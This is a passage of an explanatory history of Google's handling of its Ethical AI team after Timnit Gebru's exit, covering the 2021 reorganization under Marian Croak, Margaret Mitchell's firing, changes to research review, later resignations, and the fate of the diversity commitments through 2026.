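The demand about Kacholia is the only one Google clearly met. In February 2021, it moved the team under a different vice president, who reported directly to Dean. Dean apologized that month for how Google had handled Gebru's exit, but not for the exit itself, and he did so in a memo to staff. Gebru never returned. Executives defended self-critical research at an internal meeting but did not make a public commitment there. It is unclear whether managers ever received the training.

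The team also wrote that its researchers had to be free to challenge Google's "immediate revenue agendas". This would have been much harder to grant than a new reporting line, which Google can set up in a day, because all future management would also have to let the team publish work that might cost the company money.

### Marian Croak's appointment

The new vice president was Marian Croak, one of Google's few Black executives. She had helped develop the technology for phone calls over the internet, and in six years at Google had worked on the reliability of its systems and on public Wi-Fi for India's railways. Google announced on 18 February 2021 that she would lead a new center for responsible AI. The Business Standard's *Google names exec to oversee responsible AI research after staff unrest* reported that she would manage ten teams, including those working on accessibility and on fairness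 in health algorithms.

Bloomberg had broken the news the night before, so members of the Ethical AI team learned of their new boss from the press. Hanna called the appointment "a betrayal" and said it did not address the team's demands. It did partly address them, by taking Kacholia out of the reporting line. But Google had arranged the change without telling the team, which had complained for weeks about being ignored.

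Croak had been trying to mediate between staff and management. She told employees that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate. Gebru replied that she had admired Croak and "even confided in" her, and that it was "incredibly hurtful" to see Croak legitimize what Dean and his subordinates had done.

Croak's previous jobs had not involved AI ethics, but she said in an interview for Google's blog with Hejazi Moghadam (2021), *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google*, that her doctoral dissertation dealt partly with what makes groups biased against each other. She also said the field had "quite a lot of conflict" and that she wanted people to discuss it "in a more diplomatic way". This was a fair description of the field, but to a team that had just lost one leader and whose other leader could not get into her email, it probably sounded like a request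 to tone down their complaints.

### The end of the inquiry

The next day, Friday 19 February, Dean told staff that the inquiry Pichai had announced in December was over. Google did not disclose the findings. "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity," Dean wrote in a memo quoted in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*. "And for that, I am sorry." He also regretted that Gebru's exit had led some people to question their place at Google.

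Dean announced that diversity and inclusion would count in the performance reviews of employees at vice president level and above, and would partly determine their pay. He also said Google would simplify how it approved research for publication. KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* added that human resources staff would review sensitive departures and that Google would more than double its employee retention staff. The promised changes also included reports to Alphabet's board.

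Gebru tweeted that she had asked for things and got fired, and that three months later Google had decided it should probably do some of them "without holding anyone accountable for their actions". She had a point about the pay rule, because she had complained before her exit that leaders faced no consequences for ignoring diversity, and linking their pay to diversity would create one.

The unpublished findings are a bigger problem than the wording of the apology. A human resources review of sensitive exits is a sensible remedy if Google made the right decision about Gebru but carried it out badly, and a poor one if the decision was retaliation. No one can tell which of these Google concluded, or whether the inquiry covered the question, without reading the findings.

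### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell tweeted "I'm fired" later that day. Google had locked her out of its systems five weeks earlier, while it investigated why she had downloaded many files and shared them outside the company. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

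An anonymous source told Axios that Mitchell had used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Another told Bloomberg that Mitchell was sending emails she and Gebru had exchanged about their experiences of discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

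These accounts are mostly compatible. Emails about discrimination at work are likely to mention other employees, so Google and the sources may be describing some of the same files. The term "business-sensitive" is harder to reconcile with the sources' account, and Google did not identify the documents in its statement.

Companies have good reasons to forbid employees from copying internal files, and a manager who used a script to do it could expect trouble at almost any company. But people who suspect discrimination have few ways to preserve evidence, because they lose access to it when they lose their jobs. Curley alleged that this had happened to her, and Mitchell had seen it happen to Gebru six weeks before Google suspended Mitchell's access.

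Google's case against Mitchell therefore looks stronger than its case against Gebru, at least on the rules. But the timing was terrible, because Google dismissed Mitchell on the day it promised to handle sensitive departures more carefully, and the day after a reorganization meant to give her team a fresh start.

### New rules for reviewing research

Google Research also held a staff meeting that Friday, and Reuters heard a recording of it. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide its authors through the review. She promised that everyone would have it before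 July and said most papers would need no extra vetting. She also announced that a consulting firm would examine racial equity in the division.

Ghahramani told the meeting that Google had to "be comfortable with that discomfort" of research critical of itself. Eleven days earlier, Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had emailed hundreds of colleagues about the company's edits to a paper he co-wrote, which showed that language models can reproduce personal data from their training text. He wrote that company lawyers had made him and his co-authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete references to Google technology. He called the edits "deeply insidious". Google answered that it had no objection to the subject, and that its lawyers had edited the paper thoroughly because it used some legal terms inaccurately. This could explain why they removed the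 word "breach", but not why they changed "concerns", which is not a legal term.

A questionnaire could make such a review more predictable without reducing the lawyers' power. In another February memo, according to Bloomberg, Dean gave the legal department a permanent role in sensitive research. He also told the ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he meant that they should discuss existing techniques, not invent new ones. That is a reasonable standard for a survey of a field, but it also gives managers another reason to object to a critical paper.

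### Later departures and the promise to double the staff

Samy Bengio, who had managed both Gebru and Mitchell, resigned on 6 April 2021. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reported that the February reorganization had reduced his responsibilities by moving the Ethical AI team to Croak. Both women had considered him an ally. His farewell email mentioned neither of them, and he said only that he was leaving for other opportunities, so it would be a mistake to count his resignation as a protest like David Baker's or Kannan's.

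In an internal poll that spring, 62% of Dean's staff approved of his record on diversity and inclusion, down 27 percentage points in a year. Members of the Ethical AI team said they had no leaders or direction, and some were interviewing for jobs elsewhere.

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 over the coming years and increase their funding. She gave no timetable or budget. The 200 referred to her whole organization, of which the Ethical AI team was only a small part. A month earlier Google had said that "hundreds" of its employees worked on responsible AI, so it was evidently counting different groups each time.

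A year later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* followed up on Google's promise. "That definitely hasn't happened," said Hanna, who had thought the pledge "marketing-oriented" from the start. Croak replied that Google was "continuing to grow our teams working on Responsible AI" and investing more in the area, but the company would not give staff or funding figures, which could have settled the matter. Hanna had left nine months after the announcement, too soon to judge a promise about the coming years.

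Even that number might have been hard to interpret. Tulsee Doshi, the organization's head of product, said it had started from five or six teams, not ten, and that the accessibility team had since moved to another part of Google. She thought uniting the groups had made collaboration easier, and gave the example of progress on producing "model cards", short documents describing an AI model, more automatically across the company.

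Former and current staff worried more about the group's influence than its size. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the organization, said Google was "heading in the right direction", but that product teams outside research did not have to get an ethics review from his group. They came if someone persuaded them that a review would improve the product. Dylan Baker, a software engineer who had been on the Ethical AI team, saw little incentive for product teams to change anything for ethical reasons. Hanna said that getting approval to publish was still difficult, and that a paper's reception could depend on who reviewed it. Google had promised new rules by July 2021, but it declined to say whether it had changed the review process.

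Hanna and Dylan Baker both resigned from Google in February 2022. Hanna's last day was 2 February, exactly a year after Kannan's. In letters that the Tech Workers Coalition published, they blamed the company as a whole more than any one decision. Hanna wrote that Google Research had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. At one staff meeting, an executive said there were too few Black women in the division to report their survey answers without risking their anonymity. Dylan Baker, who had joined in 2017 through a fixed-term program for new graduates, heard managers speak earnestly about diversity while the people they hired "looked the same to me year after year".

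Their letters are better evidence about the Ethical AI team than David Baker's or Kannan's statements, because they had worked in it. But they were not neutral, because they were leaving to work for Gebru at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she had founded after leaving Google. Hanna became its director of research. Both praised their former colleagues, and Hanna described the team as still one of the most inclusive she had known. According to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026), Gebru received a Right Livelihood Award in September 2026 "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". The award is an international prize for work towards a more just and peaceful world.

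### The promises in 2025 and 2026

Google dropped its diversity hiring targets on 5 February 2025, when Fiona Cicconi, Alphabet's chief people officer, told staff that "in the future we will no longer have aspirational goals". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company was also reviewing its other diversity programs, partly because it sells services to the US government and President Trump had ordered federal contractors to curb such programs. Google kept its internal employee groups, including the Black Googler Network. Alphabet also removed a commitment to "making diversity, equity, and inclusion part of everything we do" from its annual report, where it had appeared every year from 2021 to 2024.

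The best-known target was Pichai's, set in 2020, to increase the share of leaders from underrepresented groups by 30% by 2025. Liedtke (2025), in *Google scraps diversity hiring goals*, cited Google's diversity reports, which showed that the Black share of leaders rose from 2.6% to 5.1% between 2020 and 2024 and the Hispanic share from 3.7% to 4.3%. The combined share rose by about half, from 6.3% to 9.4%, although Google's method counts some people in both groups. On these numbers, Google seems to have passed the 30% mark before it gave up targets, mainly because the Black share nearly doubled. The chief diversity officer said in 2024 that the company had met 60% of its five-year goals. Outsiders may find it harder to track later changes, since Jackson (2025), in *Google Halts Its Diversity and Inclusion Hiring Goals*, reported that Google was considering whether to stop publishing the annual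 report.

At least part of the link between diversity and executive pay lasted a few years. In April 2021, in a letter published with Alphabet's *Notice of 2021 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2021), the chair of Alphabet's board announced a bonus for Google's senior executives from 2022 that would depend partly on environmental, social and governance goals. Each executive could receive up to $2 million a year, according to CRN's *Top Alphabet/Google Execs Get Salary Boosts, Stock Awards*. Unlike Dean's promise, the bonus covered only the most senior executives and also rewarded them for environmental results.

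Alphabet ended the bonus on 28 February 2025, about three weeks after Cicconi's email. Alphabet (2026) said it had moved the $2 million into stock awards, whose payout depends on how Alphabet's shareholder returns compare with those of other large companies. That formula does not include diversity, but diversity may still count in the reviews of the many vice presidents whose pay Alphabet does not publish.

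The board's oversight of inclusion has lasted longer. In April 2021, the committee responsible for executive pay was called the Leadership Development and Compensation Committee. Alphabet later added "Inclusion" to the name. Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee Charter*, revised in January 2026, makes the committee responsible for overseeing inclusion and requires it to report regularly to the full board. The charter sets no targets, so the committee can fulfil this duty whether or not Google's workforce becomes more diverse.

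There is no comparable public evidence about the other changes announced in February 2021, the human resources review of sensitive exits and the larger retention staff. In August 2026, Pichai announced that Dean, the executive who had announced those changes, was also leaving, after 27 years, to start a company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Google would invest in the company.
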